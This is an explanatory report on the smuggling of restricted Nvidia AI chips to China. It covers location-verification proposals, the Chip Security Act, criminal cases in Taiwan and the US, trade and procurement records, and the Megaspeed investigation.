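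The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for mandatory checks, estimates that the method can locate a chip to within about 50 miles and argues that a software update would be enough to add the checks. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research center at Georgetown University, estimates about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A distance of 20 miles (32 kilometers) corresponds to a round trip of only about 0.3 milliseconds, so this accuracy requires measuring servers near the chip and very little delay between them and the chip. Export enforcement can manage with much less accuracy, except for sites close to China's border. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), a commentary for the Heritage Foundation, mentions a successful demonstration of the method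 on Nvidia's H100, a chip older than the H200.

### Nvidia's location software

Nvidia already offers a tool that can do some of this, a free monitoring service called Fleet Intelligence that was originally optional for data-center operators. The operator installs a small program on each server, and the program sends readings on the GPUs, power, temperature and network to Nvidia's service. According to Converge Digest, the program only reads data and does not change the server's settings. Its health checks use DCGM, the same software that collects the readings in Lava's survey, but the readings go to a managed service rather than an open web page.

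EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the service covers more than 100,000 GPUs and uses readings and signal delay to judge whether chips are at their authorized sites. Nvidia has sold millions of data-center GPUs, so most are still not covered. The service can also request signed proof of a GPU's identity and firmware, but Converge Digest notes that this works only for Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin generation, so a B300 should qualify but an H200 would not.

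On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the United States will have to use Fleet Intelligence. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) adds that Nvidia is setting up a team for national security and global intelligence. Voltgrid News notes that the company gave no start date. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* had described a narrower step that required cloud providers in the region to join a monitoring program to become official partners.

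A chip's location doesn't show who is using it, because customers can rent chips remotely. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that Nvidia now asks neoclouds for their customers' names and capacity needs before it allocates chips. Nvidia declined to comment on the report.

Smugglers have no reason to run the software, so Nvidia would mostly have to look for chips that fail to report. If a Malaysian neocloud buys 1,000 B300s and only 968 check in, Nvidia can ask where the other 32 are. That could catch a neocloud that sells part of its order to China, but it would be much less effective against a shell company that buys servers from a reseller and never claims to be a cloud provider.

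### China's backdoor objections

The Chinese government has treated location tracking in Nvidia's chips as a security threat since at least the summer of 2025. Schneier (2025), in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, quotes a report that China's cyber regulator had called Nvidia to a meeting over "serious security issues" involving the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator said unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could be tracked and shut down remotely. A week later, a Chinese state-affiliated outlet published a technical analysis warning of surveillance, data theft and interference with AI development, according to MLex (2025), a regulatory news service. Nvidia denied that its chips contain backdoors or kill switches.

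The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that delay-based checks are not a backdoor, or hidden way into a system, because the owner would control the software and could see what it does. This answers the charge of hidden access better than it answers Beijing's broader worry, since a Chinese data center that ran the checks would still be reporting regularly to an American company under American law. Beijing could respond by discouraging purchases even of chips that Washington is willing to license. The objection matters little for smuggled B300s, whose owners would refuse to run the software anyway.

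### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require some form of verification. Eight House members from both parties introduced it in May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an early version that would have required location verification within 180 days and made exporters report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

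The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a looser version in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the main provisions. The Commerce Department would have up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips sent to or moved within foreign countries. The mechanism would have to allow reliable detection of diversion "to the maximum extent practicable", and the department could choose among several kinds, including a delay-based check and a periodic audit at the buyer's site. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund also quotes a clause under which the bill may not be read as requiring a kill switch or geofencing (disabling a chip outside a permitted area).

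Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, makes the fair criticism that "periodic" audits need not be surprise audits. An owner who has diverted servers could borrow others for an announced visit and fool an auditor who only counts machines. Comparing each GPU's identifier with the sales records would expose the swap.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia told him otherwise in private. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), relaying an MIT Technology Review interview, quotes him describing the company's reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster said Nvidia never put this in writing, and the company did not respond to the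 magazine. Nvidia's plan to require foreign neoclouds to use Fleet Intelligence has since made the industry group's claim harder to defend, at least for newer chips in professionally run data centers.

The Chip Security Act was close to passing in early December 2026 but was not yet law. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott signaled support for a group of chip export bills, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, writes that his was the last approval needed to attach three of them, including the Chip Security Act, to the annual defense bill. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century. Another of the three, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, replacing the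 current presumption of denial with a statutory ban.

If the Chip Security Act becomes law in December 2026 with the committee's deadline unchanged, the Commerce Department could wait until December 2027 to impose the requirement. The provision applies to chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred, so it would not automatically cover B300s that are already abroad and stay where they are. To locate the 32 chips, investigators would still have to work from Lava's records and what Nvidia and the server makers know about the buyers.

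## Criminal cases over smuggled Nvidia servers

Taiwanese prosecutors allege that 74 servers with B300 chips reached customers in China. If each server held the usual eight chips, that would be 592 B300s, more than 18 times as many as Lava found on China Telecom's network. US prosecutors have brought larger cases since 2025, mostly over older Nvidia chips. Two of the central defendants in the US cases have pleaded guilty, but none of the main cases appears to have gone to trial.

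### The B300 case in Taiwan

The Keelung District Prosecutors' Office, in a port city near Taipei, indicted nine people on August 24, 2026. Only one worked for Nvidia, although some coverage described all nine as its employees. ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026), an Associated Press report, lists one defendant from Nvidia and two from Super Micro Computer, a California company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. The Korea Times (2026) adds one employee each from Albatron Technology, a Taiwanese hardware company, and Chief Telecom, a Taiwanese data-center operator (not China Telecom).

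Eight of the nine face charges of breach of trust and forgery over the exports, according to the Taipei Times (2026). Prosecutors accuse the ninth of siphoning money from a distributor involved in the scheme, which is probably why some headlines mentioned only eight defendants. The Next Web's *Taiwan indicts Nvidia manager over chips shipped to China* (2026) calls this the first known criminal case against an Nvidia employee over AI chip smuggling, though a Texas businessman had pleaded guilty in another case over smuggled Nvidia chips ten months earlier.

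Prosecutors allege that the group ordered 130 B300 servers from Super Micro and submitted false papers stating that a rented facility in Taiwan would house them. Anyone buying more than eight high-end AI servers must undergo an on-site check, according to a document from the prosecutors' office, so the order should have led to a visit to the rented facility. Some of the defendants allegedly also created fake websites and set up a company in Japan. Prosecutors call Chang, the Nvidia manager, the "key figure" who authorized the release of the B300s.

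The Associated Press report gives the number of servers on each route. The chip counts assume eight per server.

| Alleged route | Servers | B300 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Through Indonesia to China | 50 | 400 |
| Directly to China | 16 | 128 |
| Through Japan and Hong Kong to China | 8 | 64 |
| Bound for Japan, but stopped in Taiwan | 56 | 448 |
| Total | 130 | 1,040 |

Prosecutors do not appear to have published a value for the servers. If an eight-GPU B300 server costs about $500,000 outside China, the 74 that got through were worth roughly $37 million and all 130 about $65 million. Buyers in China may have paid much more.

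Breach of trust means acting against the interests of someone whose affairs one manages, such as an employer. A Taiwanese court could therefore convict the defendants for deceiving Nvidia and Super Micro without deciding whether they broke US export rules. It might also not need to establish who ended up using the chips.

The investigation became public in May, when a court approved the detention of three men suspected of forging documents to send servers to Hong Kong and possibly China, according to Focus Taiwan's *Three detained over alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips to Hong Kong*. By the time of the indictment, several suspects were in custody and one was at large, TaiwanPlus reported in *Nvidia Manager Among Nine Indicted Over China Chip Sales*. ABC News reported that prosecutors want five-year prison sentences for four of the defendants, including Chang, while TaiwanPlus gives up to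 six years.

No verdict had been reported by early December 2026, so the account of the 74 delivered servers remains an allegation. The alleged attempt to export the other 56 is easier to check because Taiwanese customs officers stopped those servers and still had them in August. Nvidia said it would work with the authorities to resolve the allegations. Super Micro said its cooperation had led to the arrest of its two former employees.

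### The Super Micro case in New York

Super Micro servers are also at the center of the largest US case. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a press release from March 2026, sets out the charges against three men:

- Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro who was then a senior vice president and board member.
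- Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in the company's Taiwan office. (The Nvidia manager in the Keelung case is another Chang.)
- Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

Liaw and Chang allegedly directed executives at a Southeast Asian company to order servers that were really for customers in China. Prosecutors identify this buyer only as "Company-1". Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan, which sent them on to Company-1. A logistics company then repacked them and shipped them to China. Nobody involved had an export license.

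Company-1 paid Super Micro $2.5 billion for servers in 2024 and 2025. News reports usually describe a scheme to divert $2.5 billion worth of technology, but the Department of Justice does not claim that all of the servers went to China. Its only figure for the diversion covers a few weeks in the spring of 2025, when at least $510 million worth of servers allegedly went there. Prosecutors probably believe that much of the rest did too, since they describe "massive quantities" of diverted servers.

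At $300,000 to $500,000 for an eight-GPU server, $510 million would buy roughly 1,000 to 1,700 servers, or 8,000 to 14,000 GPUs. The true number of servers may be near or below 1,000, because an FBI official quoted in the press release spoke of "hundreds of servers". The indictment refers to H100, H200 and B200 chips, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the charges. The indictment does not appear to cover B300s.

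As Company-1's orders grew, Super Micro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and began audits. Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor, managed the auditors' access to Company-1's sites and helped produce false leases. The leases made it look as if Company-1 had enough data-center space for all the servers it was buying.

The group also allegedly used thousands of dummy servers, which looked like Super Micro's products but did not work. In August 2025 the company's compliance team counted 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Prosecutors allege that these were dummies and that the real servers were already in China.

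Some of the same dummies were ready for the Commerce Department's own inspection that December. The day before, a surveillance camera recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers. Sun then allegedly answered questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm. If the inspectors had asked to switch on a few servers and read the GPUs' identifiers, they would have discovered the dummies immediately.

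Sun pleaded guilty in Manhattan on October 8, 2026, according to *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (Freifeld, 2026). *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (China Economic Review, 2026) lists four counts: export violations, smuggling, defrauding the United States and obstructing justice. The obstruction count was added to the three charges prosecutors announced in March.

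Sun has admitted taking part in a conspiracy to export servers illegally. The plea does not establish how much of the $2.5 billion went to China, and a jury could not treat it as proof of Liaw's guilt. Sun's testimony could matter more than the plea, because the agreement requires Sun to provide information and testify if prosecutors ask, EconoTimes reports. Sentencing is set for September 8, 2027, so prosecutors can call Sun as a witness against Liaw before the judge decides on Sun's punishment.

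Liaw has pleaded not guilty and left Super Micro's board, and Steven Chang has not appeared in court, according to Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*. Liaw's trial was originally due in November 2026. Patel (2026), in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, reported a delay until March 2027, after Liaw's lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena. EconoTimes lists Liaw's next court date as May 3, 2027, so the trial may have been delayed again.

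Super Micro is not a defendant, and its chief executive, Charles Liang, says the men deceived the company. The charges partly support this, since prosecutors accuse the men of lying to the company's compliance team. But Liaw co-founded the company and sat on its board, so it can't attribute the alleged scheme to a few junior employees. Grand juries also demand records from witnesses, so the subpoena doesn't mean that Super Micro will face charges.

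### The Hao Global guilty plea

Alan Hao Hsu, who lives near Houston, has admitted smuggling H100s and H200s. Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty on October 10, 2025, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. The court kept the case secret until December, while investigators arrested two other men.

The court documents cover at least $160 million worth of chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At $25,000 to $40,000 per GPU, that would be 4,000 to 6,400 GPUs. Hsu falsified shipping papers to hide what the goods were and where they were going, and received more than $50 million in wire transfers from China.

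Some of the $160 million in chips may not have reached China. The Department of Justice writes that Hsu and others "exported and attempted to export" them, and some of the completed shipments went elsewhere. Citing the plea agreement, CyberScoop reports that Hao Global sold $160 million worth of Nvidia chips to Chinese businesses, but that figure may include chips that were not delivered. Investigators in the wider case also seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash, so a substantial share of the hardware may never have arrived.

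Hao Global bought the chips from a supplier in North Carolina. Prosecutors described Hao Global as a shell company with "virtually no assets or resources", according to KEDT (2025). A supplier that looked closely at its finances might have questioned how it could pay for so many GPUs.

Hsu faced up to ten years in prison at a sentencing hearing planned for February 18, 2026. The outcome is unclear. EconoTimes's December review of five US cases mentions guilty pleas, judgments and a ruling that excluded key evidence, but does not link the judgments or the ruling to particular defendants.

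The two arrested men, Fanyue "Tom" Gong and Benlin Yuan, face separate charges, which Hsu's guilty plea doesn't prove. Gong owned a technology company in New York, and prosecutors allege that his workers disguised Nvidia GPUs for export. Yuan ran the US subsidiary of a large Beijing IT company. He allegedly recruited people to inspect the disguised GPUs and agreed to tell the inspectors not to mention China. After federal officers detained some of the equipment, he allegedly discussed what story might get it released.

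The US has since begun to license some H200 sales to China, but Hsu's exports were still illegal because the rules at the time required a license and Hsu didn't have one.

### The arrests over shipments through Malaysia and Thailand

On November 19, 2025, federal agents arrested people in Florida, Alabama and California over a much smaller trade. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) names four defendants: Hon Ning Ho, Brian Curtis Raymond, Cham Li and Jing Chen. Ho and Li allegedly used Janford Realtor, a Florida company that never took part in a real-estate transaction, to buy GPUs and export them to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Raymond allegedly supplied some of the chips through an electronics company in Alabama.

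Prosecutors describe four export attempts. Two succeeded, taking 400 A100s to China between October 2024 and January 2025. The A100 is an Nvidia data-center GPU from 2020, two generations older than Blackwell. Law enforcement stopped the other two, which involved ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers with H100s and 50 separate H200s. The defendants allegedly received $3.89 million from China for the whole scheme.

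Raymond had consulted for Corvex, an AI cloud company, and was about to become an employee. Corvex told Fortune (2025) that it had no part in the alleged activities and had withdrawn the job offer, so there is no indication that Corvex's own GPUs went to China.

All four defendants faced conspiracy and export charges that carry up to 20 years in prison per count. It is unclear whether any of them has since pleaded guilty. On December 1, 2026, EconoTimes still described the use of Janford as an allegation.

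### A failed $170 million order and a recent arrest

The Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* describes an order for 750 servers, priced at about $170 million, that Tommy Shad English placed in October 2023 for a company in Thailand. Six hundred of the servers contained chips that needed a license for export to China. English signed a certificate that the servers were not going to China and later paid more than $20 million toward the order. The order failed because the seller and the chipmaker looked into the buyer.

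The deal ran into trouble when English asked the seller to copy two partners, Stanley Yi Zheng and Matthew Kelly, on emails about a compliance review. The seller called it "odd" that Zheng's company was in China and that nobody from the Thai buyer was on the list. The chipmaker then tried and failed to verify who would use the servers in Thailand. The sale fell through, and so did a second order for 500 servers that English placed for another Thai company.

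The three men's messages make it hard to argue that they misunderstood the rules. When Kelly drafted a pitch to potential partners that mentioned customers in China, Zheng replied "DO NOT MENTION ANYTHING ABOUT CHINA" and explained that doing so would draw the US government's attention. Prosecutors charged the three men in March 2026 but have not proved the charges. None of these 1,250 servers reached China.

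In October 2026, US authorities arrested Greg Lui, a Californian who ran a company called Earthmade Computer. CNA's *US arrests man over alleged smuggling* (2026) reports that Lui allegedly sent about $300 million worth of servers to China without licenses in 2023 and 2024. That is nearly twice the value in the Hao Global case, in which Hsu has admitted the crime. Prosecutors have only recently accused Lui.

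### The usual steps of a smuggling route

Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, finds the same route in four federal cases. Most of the alleged schemes combine several of these steps:

1. A front company places the order. It may be a shell like Hao Global or a company that can plausibly buy billions of dollars' worth of servers, like Company-1. The supplier deals with the front and may never hear from the real customer.
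2. Somebody gives the supplier a false statement about who will use the servers and where. It may come with a lease, a website or a visit to a rented site. An employee of the supplier can help it through internal review, as prosecutors allege in both Super Micro cases.
3. Workers disguise the goods. In Gong's case, they allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, "SANDKYAN", and the shipping papers listed generic computer parts. Company-1's logistics firm allegedly used unmarked boxes.
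4. The servers pass through a country where the seller can legally ship them. In a Los Angeles case that EconoTimes describes, the papers named Malaysia or Singapore and looked valid, because neither destination required a license at the time.
5. A broker or logistics company delivers the servers to mainland China or Hong Kong. The customer's money travels in the opposite direction and may leave a clearer trail than the hardware.

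Smugglers can skip steps. Sixteen servers allegedly went from Taiwan to China without passing through a transit country, and Gong's workers allegedly prepared GPUs in US warehouses for shipment to China and Hong Kong.

No single company or agency sees a smuggled server's whole route. Nvidia and the server maker see the order and the end-user statement, customs officers see a crate and its papers, and the bank sees a payment that may come from a company in Hong Kong. Nvidia can therefore follow its own procedures and still supply a smuggler, especially if one of its employees is involved.

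The November 2026 license requirement for Malaysia and four other countries makes the transit step harder. But the rule would not have required a license for the original purchase in the Keelung case, because the buyers allegedly claimed that the servers would stay in Taiwan. The 56 servers bound for Japan would not have needed one either, if the Japanese buyer had been genuine. Smugglers may move more of their orders to countries that the rule doesn't cover.

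### Why the cases do not give a total

Court cases can establish that particular people knowingly sent particular servers to China. Investigators can obtain messages, bank records and camera footage that Lava could not get from an internet scan. A defendant who pleads guilty also has to admit facts that would otherwise be in dispute.

If the allegations are true, the cases also suggest a minimum size for the trade. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth of servers went to China in the Super Micro case and about $300 million worth in Lui's. With the 74 B300 servers and whatever part of Hao Global's $160 million arrived, the total is about $0.8 billion to $1 billion. If everything that Company-1 bought also went to China, the total would be about $3 billion. These shipments took place over more than two years, so neither total is an annual rate.

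Nobody can work out the full amount of smuggling from these cases without knowing what share of it investigators discover. Customs officers stopped 43 percent of the servers in the Keelung case, for example, but they may stop a different share of smuggled servers overall. If the group had quit after the first 74 servers, there might have been no case. Investigators may also be more likely to find large schemes, which involve more people and money, or careless ones, which leave more evidence.

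The number of cases could rise because smuggling is increasing or because the government is looking harder. Dennis notes that the agency policing the trade has only a fraction of the money involved in it, so there may be many leads it cannot follow up.

Prosecutors also work slowly. Lui's arrest came about two years after the last of the alleged shipments, and the Super Micro charges came ten months after the $510 million in diversions. The Keelung case moved quickly by comparison. Many cases over B300s smuggled in 2026 may therefore not become public until 2027 or 2028, and newer chips will tend to be underrepresented in today's court files.

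No prosecutor has publicly tied any case to the 32 chips on China Telecom's network. The Keelung case is the most plausible link, because it involves B300s and the first detentions came in May 2026, the month of Lava's last spring scan. Servers that left Taiwan before the detentions could have been online by the time of that scan. But a different smuggler could have supplied the chips. Investigators might be able to determine whether they came from the Keelung servers by comparing Lava's GPU identifiers with Super Micro's records for the 74 servers in that case.

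## Customs records, tenders and servers traced to Chinese sites

Journalists and researchers have used government and lender records to trace restricted Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers. The most detailed case involves a GB300 rack with 72 Blackwell Ultra GPUs, more than twice as many as Lava found on China Telecom's network. A Shanghai company pledged the rack as security for a loan, and the rack's serial number led to a Taiwanese manufacturer and a customer in Malaysia.

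### What the documents contain

Investigators mainly use four kinds of document:

- Customs declarations name the sender and the receiver of a shipment and give its description, value, weight and tariff code. Some countries release these records or let data companies sell them.
- Tender documents show what a public institution wants to buy. A later award notice names the winning supplier and the price.
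- Company registers list directors and shareholders, which can connect an importer in one country to an owner in another.
- Loan filings describe equipment that a borrower has pledged or leased. Lenders register these claims so that nobody can pledge the same server twice, and some filings include serial numbers.

Tariff codes are too broad to identify a chip. Their first six digits follow an international system that groups computers by general type, so a B300 server can have the same code as a server with no GPU. Investigators have to rely on the written description, which sometimes names the model, and on the price. A server declared at $400,000 probably contains expensive GPUs.

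A clerk can also enter the wrong code by mistake, and a smuggler can falsify the entire form. In the Texas case, Gong's workers allegedly shipped GPUs as generic computer parts under an invented brand. A search for "H100" in customs data would miss those shipments. Such searches mostly find shippers who described restricted goods honestly, either because they didn't know the rules or didn't expect US officials to check Vietnamese customs records.

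### Chinese universities' purchases

C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that researches illicit trade, searched Chinese procurement contracts dated between July 1, 2025 and January 15, 2026. Its July fact sheet, *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), reports that universities and research institutions obtained at least 56 restricted chips worth about $1.7 million, or roughly $30,000 each. Many of the chips were part of large orders for many kinds of equipment, and the sellers were often regional companies not authorized to sell Nvidia products.

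The fact sheet gives four examples, and they are weaker than the total suggests:

| Buyer | Hardware | Status |
|---|---|---|
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute | 4 A100 GPUs | Contract awarded |
| Peking University Health Science Centre | An Nvidia network switch, with Dell storage and a Huawei server | Contract awarded |
| Minzu University of China | A facial recognition server | Contract awarded |
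| Shanghai Maritime University | 2 A800 GPUs and 10 RTX 4090 gaming cards | Tender only |

Only the first is an awarded contract that names a restricted AI chip. The Peking University switch falls under US export controls, but it connects computers and does no AI calculations. C4ADS doesn't name the chip in the Minzu University server, and Shanghai Maritime University had not yet chosen a supplier. The other contracts behind the total of 56 may be stronger evidence, but C4ADS keeps them in its own files and offers them on request.

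Even the four A100s may have entered China legally before the controls of October 2022. A reseller may have kept some in a warehouse or removed them from an older data center. In April 2024, Reuters found that Chinese institutions had obtained restricted chips in servers made by Gigabyte, Dell and Super Micro, but it similarly could not establish whether the resellers had bought the servers before the US tightened its rules.

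Old stock is a less likely explanation for chips released after the controls began. Procurement records show that Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an bought H200s, which Nvidia began shipping in 2024. By then, exporting a chip that powerful to China required a license. The university does extensive defense research and has been on a US export blacklist for more than two decades, so it is very unlikely to have had one.

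Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post Washington export controls* describes a New York Times review of 3,800 procurement records for high-end chips and computing. In about 500 cases, Chinese military units were trying to get Nvidia hardware. The records run from 2019 to 2025, so some of the requests came before the controls, and the units may not have received what they requested.

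Plans for data centers can be even weaker evidence that chips were delivered. 3DTested's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* relays Bloomberg's findings from investment documents, tenders and filings, mostly for projects in the western regions of Xinjiang and Qinghai. (Hopper is the chip generation that includes the H100 and H200.) One site was to receive about 80,500 of the GPUs. A developer may announce such a number to win land, electricity or a subsidy before it has a supplier. Counting the 115,000 as smuggled chips would give a total about two thousand times larger than the 56 that C4ADS found in contracts.

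### Shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia

Trade records can show how a chip traveled, which a Chinese purchase contract normally doesn't. A 2024 investigation by C4ADS and The New York Times used both. The researchers reviewed more than 100,000 Chinese procurement documents and identified 12 state-affiliated buyers of restricted Nvidia chips. Some of these buyers were on the US Entity List for supporting China's military. Foreign organizations on that list need a license to receive American technology.

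The researchers also found a Vietnamese company that appeared to import servers from Taiwan, listed in import records as containing restricted Nvidia chips. According to other records, the same company sent "similar server hardware" to a recipient in Beijing. The records are strong evidence of a trade route, but they don't quite prove that restricted chips went to Beijing, since the company could have kept the Taiwanese servers and sent different ones. Matching serial numbers on the import and export records would have shown that the servers were the same.

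C4ADS extended this work in *Covert Compute*, published in September 2026. It identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, an average of $268,000 each, which was close to the price of one eight-GPU server at the time. If each shipment contained one such server, the total was about 400 GPUs.

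The shipments and the university contracts add up to about $15 million, a small fraction of the amount alleged in the Super Micro case. C4ADS (2026) argues that its findings "almost certainly understate" the trade, because it counted only chips that the documents named and covered only about six months of procurement. These are reasonable grounds for thinking the total is too low, but they don't show by how much.

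### Megaspeed's imports

The third part of *Covert Compute* covers Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based neocloud with far larger imports. The company imported $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025. At $30,000 to $40,000 per GPU, including a share of the server, that would be roughly 115,000 to 150,000 GPUs.

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls* traces Megaspeed to 7Road International, a Chinese gaming company. The businesswoman Alice Huang founded Megaspeed as a separate company in 2023. Nvidia approved it as a partner within four days, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), and it later became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia.

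In October 2025, the New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* reported that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary had bought nearly $2 billion worth of Nvidia's most advanced products. Most came through the US branch of a Chinese company, which Senator Cotton's office identified in a letter as Inspur, a server maker under US sanctions. Reporters who visited Megaspeed's Singapore office on a weekday found two employees.

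The letter also mentions a Malaysian data center where US officials found export-controlled chips still in their boxes. The chips may have been held there until power and cooling were ready, which often takes longer than getting chips, or they may have been held for shipment abroad.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) recounts that Bloomberg compared Megaspeed's imports with its data centers in Malaysia and found a gap of tens of thousands of chips. This gap is the most suspicious part of the import evidence, but some of the chips could be in storage, with another operator, or in Indonesia, where the company also operates. Showing how many are missing would require a count at every site, with serial numbers.

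Sales to Megaspeed after November 2023 would have needed a license if Megaspeed had a Chinese parent company, even if every chip stayed in Southeast Asia. C4ADS describes a "web" of owners who may have ties to China, but a Chinese private shareholder would not necessarily make a license mandatory.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it follows all applicable US and local laws. It also says Alice Huang left in August 2025. When The New York Times asked about the company, the US Commerce Department would not confirm or deny an investigation, and Singapore's home affairs ministry declined to comment. Malaysia's trade ministry said it had recently strengthened its oversight of AI chip exports.

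### Nvidia's cutoff and the later imports

Nvidia says it cut Megaspeed off in 2025. Drawing on a November 17, 2026 joint statement from the Commerce and Justice departments, *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) reports that US authorities opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put the company on an internal "no-sell" list. That month, US and Singaporean officials inspected a site and interviewed Alice Huang, then Megaspeed's chief executive.

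But the no-sell list did not stop Megaspeed from getting Nvidia hardware. Bloomberg found that the company imported $787 million worth after the cutoff, about a sixth of the $4.6 billion. Nvidia may have stopped its own sales while other companies kept supplying the hardware, because most customers buy Nvidia chips inside servers from manufacturers and resellers. Some of the later shipments may also have filled orders that a supplier had accepted before the cutoff.

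Reuters found in shipping records from ImportGenius, a trade-data company, that Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary imported Nvidia hardware between 2024 and 2026. One of the suppliers was Giga Computing, a unit of the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte. The records show that hardware got through despite Nvidia's cutoff, but because the imports went to Indonesia, they don't show that chips went to China.

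Thairath Online noted that Nvidia had repeatedly said it found no evidence of diversion by Megaspeed. That doesn't necessarily contradict the no-sell list, since a supplier may drop a customer as a precaution once investigators ask for sales records. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has since testified to the Senate about Megaspeed.

On November 23, 2026, the Commerce Department moved to put Megaspeed and six other companies in Southeast Asia on the Entity List. Most of the six were Megaspeed affiliates, and one, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a Singaporean subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) quotes the official reason, a "significant risk" of the companies "being or becoming involved" in diversion. The department can list a company for that risk without proving that it has diverted anything.

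Alice Huang also faces unproven allegations that she spied for Beijing. The allegations have no bearing on whether the trade records are accurate, and the records contain no evidence of spying.

### Servers pledged for loans

Import records stop at the border of Malaysia or Indonesia. Chinese loan filings start at the other end, with equipment that a company in China says it has. Reuters examined dozens of them in a central-bank registry and found up to 764 AI servers and computing modules listed by companies linked to Alice Huang's relatives and associates. The Korea Times' *Alice Huang-linked firms listed $270 mil. in AI servers in China* (2026) carries the report. The total consists of two groups:

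- Century Litong, a company that rents out servers, used up to 512 of them in five leasing arrangements between May and December 2024. They had a declared value of about $200 million.
- Wuhu Century Longteng pledged 252 computing modules for a $70 million loan from Ping An Bank in April 2026. The documents don't say where the modules are.

Four of Century Litong's five arrangements listed equipment at the Yangtze River Delta AI supercomputing center, a $6.3 billion complex in Shanghai. An inventory for the site also listed more than 10,000 Nvidia ConnectX-7 network cards. Eight-GPU servers often have one such card per GPU, and at that ratio 10,000 cards would be enough for about 1,250 servers. The cards could also be spares or be used with other companies' chips.

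Reuters notes that the records don't establish that the servers contained banned chips, or when they entered China. One filing shows why this is hard to establish. It lists 128 servers with eight GPUs each, or 1,024 in total, and a combined computing power of "989 PFLOPs", which is about 970 trillion operations per second for each GPU. Nvidia rates the H100 at 989 trillion for 16-bit numbers, so somebody probably multiplied that rating by 1,000 instead of 1,024.

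But the H200 and the H800 have the same rating. Nvidia designed the H800 for China by slowing the links between chips without slowing this kind of arithmetic, and Chinese companies could buy it without a license until autumn 2023. The 1,024 GPUs could therefore be smuggled H100s or legal H800s that arrived the year before the lease. The declared price of up to $450,000 per server is consistent with either, because both chips became expensive in China after the US stopped the legal supply.

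Tencent, a Chinese technology company that announced a partnership in 2020 to develop the site, told Reuters that it had never owned or operated the project and had no commercial relationship with Megaspeed. Reuters received no response from Nvidia, Century Litong or AVIC, a state-backed aviation and defense group whose financing arm paid for 128 of the servers.

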